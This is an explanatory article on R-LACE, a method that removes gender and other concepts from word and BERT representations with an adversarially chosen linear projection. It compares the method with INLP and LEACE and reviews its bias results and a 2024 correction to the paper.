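# R-LACE: erasing a concept from model representations with an adversarial linear projection

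## What is linear concept erasure, and what did earlier methods leave undone?

R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) is a method for removing one chosen kind of information, such as gender, from the vectors a neural network uses to encode words or texts. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) presented it at ICML in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. The method searches for a few directions in the vector space whose removal stops linear classifiers, a class of simple predictors, from recovering the information. The other two authors, Yoav Goldberg and Ryan Cotterell, had co-written much of the earlier work described below.

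### Representations, classifiers and projections

A language model represents each word or text as a list of D numbers, called its representation. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe store one fixed vector, a word embedding, for each word, often with D = 300. Google's 2018 model BERT computes a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the surrounding sentence, and its base version has D = 768. Nobody assigns meanings to the coordinates. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect associations in the training text, including stereotypes.

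In this literature, a concept is a property for which each representation has a label. Here the property is usually binary gender. Concept erasure edits the representations so that some class of predictors can no longer recover the label. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of a representation x, θ₁x₁ + … + θ_Dx_D, and picks a label according to which side of a threshold the sum falls on. The weights define a direction in the space, and only x's position along that direction affects the outcome, so deleting the direction makes that particular classifier useless.

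Orthogonal projection does the deleting. Take k directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, and write them as the rows of a matrix W. The projection is then

P = I − WᵀW,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying x by P subtracts whatever x has along the k rows. The matrix is symmetric, and P² = P, because a second application finds nothing left to subtract. Px is also the closest point to x among all vectors with no component along the erased directions, and for this reason people who work on erasure regard the projection as a small edit.

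With D = 2 and k = 1, let W be the single row (0.6, 0.8). Suppose one word sits at (2, 1) and another at (0.2, −1.4). Their weighted sums are 2 and −1, so a classifier with these weights and a threshold of zero separates them. The projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first word and −1 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second. Both words land at (0.8, −0.6), so no predictor can distinguish them. Words in a real vocabulary differ along hundreds of other directions, though, and several of those may also correlate with gender.

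### What erasure is for

The older motive for concept erasure is fairness. A system that screens job applications may infer an applicant's gender from the text, and an employer may want to prevent this entirely. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* that a model can use a concept only if its inputs and hidden states carry information about it. If no classifier in a family that is expressive enough relative to the model can predict the concept better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either. Linear classifiers may not be expressive enough when the model is a deep network.

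The second use is to test whether a model relies on a property. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting the property and observing how the model's behaviour changes. In tests on BERT, a probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) reduced it to 62%.

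Such a test is more informative when the eraser removes fewer directions. To erase the labels of grammatical dependencies between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. Since either deletion removes nearly the whole space, it is hard to attribute the drop to the loss of grammatical information in particular. The part-of-speech result is far more convincing, because erasing those labels took 264 directions, and deleting 264 random ones left accuracy at 90%.

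### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, started the line of work that leads to R-LACE. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and began with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". For each pair they took the mean μ of the two vectors and the deviation of each word w from it, and summed these into a matrix,

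C = Σ over pairs of ½ Σ (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the pairs differ most, which are the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. One direction explained most of the variation among the ten pairs, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction.

They then edited the vocabulary in two steps. "Neutralize" removes the gender direction from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescales the vector to length 1. "Equalize" adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction, where their components are equal and opposite. After both steps, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

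The procedure assumes that gender sits in a linear subspace, the space spanned by some set of directions. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, and pointed out that there is no prior reason a complicated social phenomenon should fit it. They tested it by building non-linear versions of the same method with kernel PCA, which maps the vectors into a much larger space and looks for the main axes there. The non-linear versions did no better than the linear one on tests of stereotyped associations, and Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias. This supports a modest form of the hypothesis, but the R-LACE paper states a stronger one, that the subspace contains all the gender information. The comparison cannot establish the stronger form, because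 the linear and non-linear versions might both miss the same gender information.

There was in fact a remainder. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, 500 from each side, and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using any labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy, against 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it still sat beside "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others; it recovered the original gender association 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3%. Their diagnosis was that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's bias and does not determine it. (The R-LACE paper describes that classifier as linear. It was a support vector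 machine with an RBF kernel, which is non-linear, so the experiment alone leaves open how much a linear classifier could have recovered.)

### Adversaries during training

Another approach uses an adversary to choose the directions. While one network learns its main task, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the first one's representations, and the first network learns to make those predictions fail. The two are usually connected by a gradient-reversal layer, which leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so the layers that produced the representation are updated to make the attribute harder to predict.

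Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information. They trained encoders on Twitter messages for two innocuous tasks while trying to hide the author's race, gender or age, with data balanced so that guessing gives 50%. The adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%, as if the attribute had been removed completely. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, it reached between 56% and 63%. Without an adversary, the figures had been 59% to 72%, so adversarial training removed some of the information, though it lowered accuracy for age by only about two points.

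Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights λ on the adversarial loss, and up to ten adversaries at once. Some settings narrowed the gap between the adversary's accuracy and that of classifiers trained afterwards, but none closed it in every case, and with ten adversaries the model no longer learned the main task. Overfitting did not explain the gap, since fresh classifiers could also find the attribute in the adversary's own training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2022, when they fine-tuned BERT against gender adversaries as a baseline for R-LACE. The adversaries ended close to chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with 98% to 99% accuracy. An encoder can evidently learn to fool its current adversary without removing the information a new classifier will use. The approach also requires retraining the network, so it is unsuitable for cleaning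 or studying a model that already exists.

### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, keeps the projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues and learns its directions from data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it for fixed representations. For a binary concept it runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
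2. Form P = I − wwᵀ and apply it to every representation. The vectors now lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of points to which it gives a weighted sum of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, delete its direction too, and continue.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than guessing the commoner label, and return the product of all the projections.

Because each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, the product of the projections is itself a projection, which is not true of such products in general. The vectors are orthogonal because a linear model with a convex loss, trained by gradient steps from zero, ends with weights that are a linear combination of its training vectors, and those vectors no longer have any component along the deleted directions. After k rounds, the result is therefore I − WᵀW, where the rows of W are the k weight vectors.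 Each deletion also does limited damage to the rest of the space. It changes the distance between two words by at most the difference between their components along w, so two equally male-biased words stay the same distance apart.

On GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words, a linear classifier at first identified the gender every time. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, which is chance. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions such as "she" minus "he" left it at 80.7%. Removing hand-picked directions therefore left gender linearly recoverable, which Gonen and Goldberg could not show with their non-linear RBF-kernel classifier. After INLP, the same type of classifier fell to chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

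The same authors then tried a task closer to real decisions, predicting a person's profession, out of 28, from a short online biography. They measured bias by the TPR gap, the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true profession, and combined the gaps for all professions into one number using a root mean square. Erasing gender across all the biographies can still leave it recoverable within one profession, among nurses for example, so in each round they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession. Afterwards they retrained the profession classifier on the cleaned vectors.

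| Representation of the biography | Gender classifiers used | Profession accuracy, before → after | TPR gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Summed FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The gap shrank by 39% to 52%, but accuracy fell by five or six points with the two dense representations. The method also required hundreds of classifiers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

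This number may reflect the procedure rather than the embeddings. INLP picks each direction because it predicts gender well, not because removing it would hurt prediction most. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain the difference for support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP mostly used. A support vector machine sets its boundary by the points nearest to it and largely ignores the bulk of each group, which can remain separable after the direction is removed. In their replication on GloVe, INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do what a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages did.

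The surplus projections have side effects. INLP had raised the agreement between GloVe similarities and human judgements on a standard test, SimLex-999, from 0.373 to 0.489, which puzzled its authors because a projection can only discard information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection left the score at 0.373, and they obtained the same rise as INLP by adding random projections unrelated to gender. Such side effects are a serious problem for anyone using erasure to find out what a model relies on.

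Their paper appeared at the end of 2022, after R-LACE. INLP itself provided no way to find the smallest sufficient set of directions or to check whether it had removed more than necessary. It also left open how few directions would be enough if a method chose them by how much their removal harms every possible linear classifier.

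## How does R-LACE find its projection?

Ravfogel and colleagues treat erasure as a game between an eraser and a predictor. The eraser picks a projection that deletes k dimensions, and the predictor then fits the best linear model to what remains. The eraser tries to find the projection that leaves even this best model with a high loss. INLP, by contrast, deletes whichever direction the current classifier uses.

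### The game

The objective is

max over P ∈ 𝒫ₖ of min over θ ∈ ℝᴰ of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ)),

with these symbols:

- xₙ is the representation of the nth word or text, and yₙ is its label.
- P is the projection, and 𝒫ₖ is the set of all orthogonal projections I − WᵀW that delete k dimensions.
- θ is the predictor's list of D weights, so θᵀPxₙ is the weighted sum it computes from the projected representation.
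- g⁻¹ turns this sum into a prediction. Linear regression uses the sum as it is, and logistic regression converts it into a probability.
- ℓ is the loss, a non-negative penalty for the mismatch between label and prediction.

The eraser chooses P before the predictor chooses θ, so P must work against every possible θ. The user sets k in advance, and Ravfogel and colleagues advise taking the smallest k that maximises the loss, because each further deletion damages the representation. They call the projection the "adversary", a term that in adversarial training refers to the predictor.

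How hard the game is to solve depends on the loss. Two losses have exact solutions, and these also show where INLP goes wrong.

### Linear regression

Stack the N representations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and suppose that both have mean zero. The squared error of a linear regression on the projected data is

‖y − XPθ‖² = ‖y‖² − 2(PXᵀy)ᵀθ + ‖XPθ‖².

Only the middle term can bring the error below ‖y‖². If P deletes the direction Xᵀy, then PXᵀy = 0 and the middle term vanishes for every θ. The predictor can then do no better than θ = 0, which means predicting zero for everyone. The eraser cannot push the error any higher, since θ = 0 is available whatever P is and always gives ‖y‖². One direction is therefore enough, and an optimal projection is

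P = I − Xᵀy yᵀX / (yᵀXXᵀy).

The vector Xᵀy measures how each coordinate varies with the label. For two groups of equal size, with labels +1 and −1, it points from one group's average to the other's. Haghighatkhah and colleagues later deleted this direction from GloVe in a single step.

INLP would instead delete the direction of the fitted regression's weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally point in a different direction. For example, suppose two words with label +1 sit at (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and two words with label −1 sit at (−3, −1) and (1, −1). The second coordinate equals the label, so the regression puts all its weight there, and INLP deletes that coordinate. This leaves 3 and −1 for the first group and −3 and 1 for the second. The group averages still differ, and a new regression reaches a squared error of 3.2, against 4 for predicting zero every time. INLP therefore needs a second round,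 which deletes the only remaining dimension.

In the same example, Xᵀy = (4, 4). Deleting this direction sends (3, 1) to (1, −1) and leaves (−1, 1) where it is. The other two words land on the same two points, so one deletion has removed everything that distinguished the groups. (Real groups will not coincide so neatly. Deleting Xᵀy makes the covariance with the label zero, but the groups can still differ in spread or shape.)

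### Partial least squares

Partial least squares scores a direction by its covariance with the label instead of by prediction error. The predictor looks for the θ with the highest value of

θᵀPSPθ / ‖Pθ‖², where S = Xᵀy yᵀX.

A higher score is now better for the predictor, so the predictor maximises it and the eraser minimises it. The score is a Rayleigh quotient, so the solution follows from the eigenvectors of S. Order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. If the eraser deletes the first k eigenvectors, the best score still available is λₖ₊₁. Deleting any other k dimensions can't lower it further. Any projection that deletes k dimensions keeps a subspace of D − k dimensions, and the first k + 1 eigenvectors span a subspace of k + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to D + 1, which is more than the D in the whole space, so the two subspaces share a direction. Every direction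 in the span of those eigenvectors scores at least λₖ₊₁.

The published formula is wrong in both versions of the paper. The original version subtracts the first D − k eigenvectors instead of the first k. The lemma in the corrected 2024 version deletes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, although a later proof in the same version correctly uses those with the largest. With a single label, for example, S has only one non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector Xᵀy, so deleting the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues would leave the whole covariance in place.

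INLP succeeds at this version of the game because the predictor's best direction is the top eigenvector, which is also the direction to delete. Ravfogel later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the R-LACE project began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, and that this "turned out to be not true for classification problems".

### From projections to the Fantope

Predicting gender labels is a classification problem. In logistic regression, g⁻¹(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) is the predicted probability of one of the two labels, and the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed form for this game, so they search for P by gradient steps. The same search works with other convex losses, such as the hinge loss of a support vector machine.

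Gradient steps do not work well with projections, because the matrices between two projections are not themselves projections. For example, in two dimensions, one projection deletes the horizontal axis and another deletes the vertical axis. The matrix halfway between them shrinks both axes by half, so it is not a projection. Almost any small step away from a projection also produces a matrix that is not a projection.

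R-LACE therefore allows partial deletions during the search. The deleted part is A = WᵀW, so P = I − A. For a true projection, A has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and D − k equal to 0. The relaxation allows any symmetric matrix A whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. If an eigenvalue is 0.3, I − A removes 30% of each vector's component along that eigenvector. The total deletion is therefore fixed at k but can be spread over many directions. These matrices form the Fantope, which is the convex hull of the true deletion matrices, meaning the set of all their weighted averages.

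The R-LACE paper uses the letter P for both the projection applied to the representations and the matrix that describes what to delete, which makes its definition of the Fantope contradictory. It defines the Fantope as the convex hull of 𝒫ₖ and requires a trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of k, but a projection that deletes k of D dimensions has trace D − k. With 300-dimensional vectors and k = 1, applying the trace-k matrix directly would keep one dimension and delete 299. The code that Ravfogel and colleagues released multiplies the representations by I minus the trace-k matrix, so the trace-k matrix describes what to delete.

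### The algorithm

The search starts from a random θ and a random A, and repeats these steps on small batches of data:

1. Hold A fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the classification loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on A that raises the loss.
3. Replace A by ½(A + Aᵀ) to make it symmetric again, then move it to the nearest point of the Fantope.

A final rounding step turns A into a projection that completely removes k directions. It takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of W and returns P = I − WᵀW.

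For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, step 2 adds a multiple of θrᵀ to A, where r = Σₙ (yₙ − pₙ)xₙ and pₙ is the predicted probability of label 1. The vector r resembles Xᵀy, with the predictor's errors in place of the labels. The update therefore depends on both the direction the classifier uses and the direction in which its errors still vary with the data, whereas INLP ignores the errors.

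Step 3 finds the nearest point of the Fantope using a method that Vincent Vu and colleagues worked out in 2013 for a different problem. The method keeps A's eigenvectors and changes only its eigenvalues. It subtracts the same number γ from each eigenvalue, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, with γ chosen so that the results add up to k.

Suppose that k = 1, so the eigenvalues must total 1, and a gradient step has produced 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1. With γ = 0, capping the largest value at 1 gives a total of 1.6. With γ = 0.5, the values become 0.9, 0 and 0, so the total is too low. Since the total can only fall as γ rises, repeatedly halving the interval finds γ = 0.45, which gives eigenvalues of 0.95, 0.05 and 0. If the optimization stopped here, the rounding step would delete the first eigenvector completely and restore the 5% taken from the second.

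### Settings and choice of the final projection

The GloVe experiments used 300-dimensional vectors for the same 15,000 gender-biased words as the INLP study, chosen by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". Ravfogel and colleagues split them into 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. They ran 50,000 iterations, updating each player once per iteration, with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 128 words. They tried every k from 1 to 20.

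For the BERT biographies, the researchers first reduced the representations to 300 dimensions with PCA. They then ran the search on the first 100,000 of 255,710 training examples, with batches of 256 and k up to 100. One reason to keep the dimension low is that every update of A requires an eigendecomposition of a D × D matrix.

The last A may not be the best one, so after every 1,000 batches on GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the eraser, trained a classifier to convergence on the projected data, and recorded its loss. At the end, they kept the projection with the highest recorded loss from about 50 candidates. They then trained separate logistic regressions to measure how much gender information remained in the test words.

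Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training failed when tested with freshly trained classifiers. That test is more dependable here than it would be with a neural network as the classifier, because fitting a logistic regression with P fixed is a convex problem. Ordinary training can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss that any θ can reach on the training data. If a fully trained classifier fails on that data, the cause is not a bad starting point or an unlucky run.

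Rounding could undo the result if the total of A's eigenvalues were spread over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on GloVe with k = 6. The six largest eigenvalues were close to 1 and the others close to 0, so rounding changed little. This check covers a single setting, but training new classifiers after the final projection would also reveal harmful rounding.

### The 2024 correction

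In the original paper, Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that projections were the only source of non-convexity in the game, and that relaxing them to the Fantope therefore made it convex–concave. In a convex–concave game, the loss is convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. Under mild conditions, it makes no difference who moves first, and there is an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

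David Schneider-Joseph, a co-author of *LEACE*, pointed out that the game does not have this form, and Ravfogel and colleagues corrected the paper in version 7 of the preprint, in November 2024. The loss is convex in θ, as the theory requires. But with θ fixed, the weighted sum θᵀPxₙ is linear in P, and a convex loss applied to a linear function is convex. The eraser is therefore maximising a convex function, where the theory requires a concave one. Relaxing the set of matrices does not fix this, because it leaves the loss unchanged.

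A game in which each player picks one number shows what can go wrong. The maximiser picks a between −1 and 1, the minimiser picks t, and the loss is (a − t)², which is convex in both a and t. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies the number and the loss is 0. If the minimiser commits first, its best choice is t = 0, and the maximiser then picks 1 or −1, making the loss 1. The game also has no equilibrium, because the minimiser does best by matching a, and the maximiser then gains by moving away.

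The original paper put the min over θ before the max over P. The eraser can then respond to any θ by deleting the direction θ, which leaves the predictor with the same output for every word. When the labels are balanced, the predictor can do no better than θ = 0, and all projections do equally well against θ = 0, so this version of the game does not single out a useful projection. The corrected version puts the eraser first, as in the formula above, and calls the game "maximin". The ICML abstract by Ravfogel and colleagues still has "minimax".

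The correction also removes an argument from the original appendix that the relaxed problem is equivalent to maximising a concave function of P and is therefore easy in principle. Ravfogel and colleagues now note that problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves all of them. That result applies to the whole class and does not show that erasing a concept is hard, and in 2023 *LEACE* provided a closed-form solution for classification.

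Less changes in practice. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that alternating gradient steps can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, and reported that the loss in their own runs did not settle smoothly. They relied instead on the periodic checks. They wrote that in every case, a long enough run at some point produced a projection after which a newly trained classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. The exact solutions for regression and partial least squares also remain valid, because their proofs do not use concavity.

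Convexity in P does help in one way. A convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the true deletion matrices. So for any fixed θ, no partial deletion can do better than the best true deletion, which may be why the eigenvalues on GloVe ended so close to 0 and 1.

The algorithm no longer guarantees that a run will find a good projection, or that a failed run means none exists. If R-LACE fails at k = 3, the cause may be the search, and removing three directions might still be enough. A success at k = 1 is easier to interpret because, once newly trained classifiers confirm it, there is no smaller number of directions to try.

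## What did R-LACE remove in experiments, and did bias fall?

Ravfogel and colleagues report that in all their experiments, removing a single direction (k = 1) with R-LACE was enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering the concept. They also write in the ICML abstract that the removal "mitigates bias by intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation". Intrinsic evaluation measures associations among the vectors, while extrinsic evaluation assesses the decisions of a system that uses them.

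### Word vectors

For the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues reused the INLP study's words, whose gender labels come from the direction between "she" and "he". A linear classifier that uses this direction separates the two groups perfectly by construction, so we learn little about GloVe from the 100% accuracy before erasure. Erasing the labels is still not trivial, because the groups also differ along many other directions. When the researchers deleted up to ten directions with the PCA method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the accuracy of gender classification hardly changed.

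After R-LACE deleted one direction, newly trained classifiers identified the gender label of test words correctly almost 50% of the time, which is chance. Deleting more directions gave the same result. With INLP, accuracy was still above chance after 20 directions had been deleted. This is evidence against the INLP study's conclusion that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, at least for the part of gender that a linear classifier can use.

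R-LACE also made the words harder to group by gender without labels, a test that earlier debiasing had failed in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues clustered the vectors and used the V-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match, to score how well the clusters matched the gender labels. The score was 1.0 for the original vectors and dropped sharply after R-LACE with k = 1. Removing one direction with INLP or PCA lowered it less.

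Much of the gender information remained after R-LACE, however. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units both still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. In the INLP study, 35 rounds reduced the same type of support vector machine to chance accuracy, while a small neural network still reached 85%. The two experiments don't match exactly, but INLP's larger deletion seems to have removed more of the non-linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the cleaned vectors only with linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network.

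For stereotyped associations they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes two groups of words, such as mathematical and artistic terms, and compares how much closer each group lies to male names than to female names. The score d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation over all the words in both groups. A score of 0 means no association, and the maximum is 2. The p-value estimates how often a random regrouping of the words would give a difference at least as large. These are the results after deleting one direction:

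| Word groups | Original d | After INLP | After R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 (p < 0.001) | 1.10 (p = 0.016) | 0.80 (p = 0.062) |
| Career and family | 1.69 (p < 0.001) | 1.15 (p = 0.007) | 0.78 (p = 0.072) |
| Science and art | 1.63 (p < 0.001) | 1.03 (p = 0.022) | 0.77 (p = 0.073) |

R-LACE roughly halved the scores, and INLP reduced them by about a third. The p-values after R-LACE are just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but this is weak evidence that the stereotypes are gone. By the usual rule of thumb a d near 0.8 is a large effect, and with word lists as short as WEAT's, an effect of that size can easily miss the threshold. (For the PCA method, the ICML paper has scores between 1.16 and 1.37. A later version of the table has 1.56 to 1.69, almost the same as the original vectors. The other figures did not change.)

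R-LACE did little damage to word meanings. On SimLex-999, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.399 to 0.392 after R-LACE, compared with 0.395 after one round of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues also listed the three nearest neighbours of 15 random words before and after R-LACE, and 13 of the lists stayed the same. In one of the two that changed, "california" replaced "government" as a neighbour of "state".

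They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of 50 × 50 greyscale face photographs, for six concepts including glasses, smiles and beards. For each concept, deleting one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of always guessing the more common label. In the edited pictures, erasing "glasses" draws something like sunglasses on every face, and erasing "smile" blurs the area around the mouth.

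### Predicting professions from biographies

The extrinsic test uses the biographies from the INLP study. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by the last-layer vector BERT computes for a marker at the start of the text. They erased gender from these vectors and then trained the profession classifier on the modified vectors.

They measured bias in two ways. The first is the TPR gap, as in the INLP study. If the classifier recognised 80% of female nurses and 65% of male nurses, the gap for nurses would be 0.15. The gaps for all 28 professions combine into

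gap = √( (1/28) Σ (gap for each profession)² ).

The second measure is the correlation, across professions, between the gap and the percentage of women. A value near 1 means that the classifier misclassifies people more often when the other sex dominates their profession.

The published numbers depend on the version of the paper. The table compares the ICML proceedings with version 7 of the preprint, the corrected one, for a BERT model that the researchers left frozen as pretrained:

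| Frozen BERT | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, before erasure | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| ICML, after R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| Version 7, before erasure | 99.84% | 79.91% | 0.029 | 0.840 |
| Version 7, after R-LACE | 52.16% | 79.21% | 0.020 | 0.463 |

In both versions, gender prediction falls to chance, profession accuracy drops by less than a point, and both measures of bias improve. The gap shrinks by 25% in one version and 31% in the other, and the correlation falls by 0.13 or 0.38, depending on the version.

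The gaps in version 7 are also about a fifth of the earlier ones. A missing final square root could explain their size, since the square roots of 0.029 and 0.020 are 0.17 and 0.14, and the INLP study had found a gap of 0.184 with BERT. This is only a guess from the magnitudes, and it can't explain why the correlations differ. The accuracies before erasure also differ, and the number of runs fell from five to three, so Ravfogel and colleagues evidently repeated the experiment. It is safer to cite the direction of the result than its size.

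INLP reduced bias at least as much as R-LACE but lowered profession accuracy more. In the ICML table, removing 100 directions with INLP brought the gap to 0.099 and the correlation to 0.604, while profession accuracy fell from 79.14% to 71.94%. In version 7, removing 50 directions brought the correlation to 0.338, well below R-LACE's 0.463, but accuracy fell by over eight points. On frozen BERT, then, R-LACE left the profession classifier more accurate than INLP did, but no fairer.

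When Ravfogel and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on the profession task, which means training the whole network for it, there was much less to gain. The ICML figures, with standard deviations across runs for the bias measures, are:

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 ± 0.011 | 0.810 ± 0.023 |
| with R-LACE, k = 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 ± 0.011 | 0.794 ± 0.025 |
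| with INLP, k = 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 ± 0.009 | 0.797 ± 0.027 |
| Trained against a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 ± 0.005 | 0.827 ± 0.012 |
| Trained against a neural adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 ± 0.004 | 0.840 ± 0.015 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so R-LACE again removed almost everything a linear classifier could use. But the gap fell by only 0.006, about half the standard deviation between runs, and the correlation barely changed. This may be because a fine-tuned network has already turned gendered cues into evidence about the profession by the last layer, where R-LACE is applied. The adversarially trained models did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on either measure of bias.

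Gender accuracy and bias also did not fall together on frozen BERT. Raising k from 1 to 100 in R-LACE left gender accuracy at about 52%, but the gap fell further, from 0.109 to 0.102, and the correlation from 0.680 to 0.615. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between the two is "not clear cut", and they urge practitioners not to regard the method as a "solution" to bias in neural models.

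### What happens when the classifier is retrained

*LEACE*, which Ravfogel and Cotterell co-wrote, includes a more revealing test on the same biographies. Its eraser, also called LEACE, reduced the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of its earlier reduction.

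Ravfogel and colleagues always retrained the profession classifier after erasure, so the right comparison for the 25% reduction they reported for R-LACE at ICML is LEACE's 20% after refitting, not its 58% before refitting. The two methods look about equally effective on this measure.

Preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender does not guarantee that decisions treat men and women alike. Complete linear erasure gives men and women the same average vector, as *LEACE* proves, so any linear score has the same average for both. Suppose there are equally many nurses and surgeons, 90% of the nurses are women, and 90% of the surgeons are men. If a linear score averaged s for surgeons and n for nurses, regardless of gender, its average would be 0.9s + 0.1n for men and 0.1s + 0.9n for women. These are equal only if s = n, in which case the average score is the same for both professions. A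 linear score whose average differs between the professions must therefore have different averages for men and women within at least one of them, and the TPR gap measures differences within professions. INLP's single-profession gender classifiers partly addressed this problem.

### An independent test

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared R-LACE with six other erasers on four datasets, each with a two-way task and an unwanted concept:

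- Bird photographs, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the concept is the background, land or water.
- Biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the concept is gender.
- Tweets, where the task is to detect whether the tweet originally mentioned another user and the concept is African-American or Standard American English.
- Online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity and the concept is whether the comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

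They took fixed vectors from pretrained models, reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA, erased the concept, and trained new logistic regressions for the task and for the concept. Their main measure is worst-group accuracy. Each dataset has four groups, such as male nurses or female surgeons, and the measure is the task accuracy in whichever group does worst. They compared only results where a linear classifier's accuracy on the concept, averaged over its two labels, was below 55%. R-LACE met this condition on all four datasets, which supports the original claim about linear erasure. The results for the task, averaged over ten random seeds, were mixed:

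| Worst-group accuracy | Before erasure | R-LACE | LEACE | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56.54% | 14.55% | 13.71% | 27.88% |
| Surgeons and nurses | 78.77% | 59.53% | 59.47% | 59.47% |
| Tweets | 39.20% | 50.80% | 50.45% | 52.05% |
| Comments | 53.29% | 53.27% | 52.59% | 55.64% |

R-LACE raised the worst-off group's score by almost 12 points on the tweets and made no difference on the comments. It lowered that group's score by 19 points on the surgeons and nurses and by 42 points on the birds. LEACE's results were within a point of R-LACE's every time, so a failure of R-LACE's search is unlikely to have caused the drops.

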